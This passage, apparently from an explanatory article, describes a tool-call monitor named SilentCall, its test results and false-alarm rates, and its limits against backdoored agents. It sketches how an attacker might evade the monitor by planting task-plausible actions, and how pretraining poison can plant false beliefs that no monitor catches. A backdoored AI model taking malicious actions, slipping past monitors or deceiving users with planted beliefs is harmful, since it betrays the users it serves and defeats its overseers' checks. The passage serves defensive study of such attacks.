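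An operator can also screen each action before it runs. The monitor in *SilentCall* uses a small classifier to flag dangerous-looking tool calls, then uses a larger model to check whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 calls, the recommended version stopped every malicious call and 1.73% of the legitimate ones, which would mean about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls daily. It added about half a second per call on average. The classifier alone took four milliseconds per call but would have raised about 164 false alarms a day for the same agent.

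All the malicious calls in that test contained the same command, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle other attacks. An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to plant an action that looks like a reasonable part of the user's task. The backdoor would then have to produce a different action for each task, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining poison can teach a model to do that.

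Monitoring actions does nothing about a planted belief. A model that recommends the wrong printer takes no action that a monitor could block.
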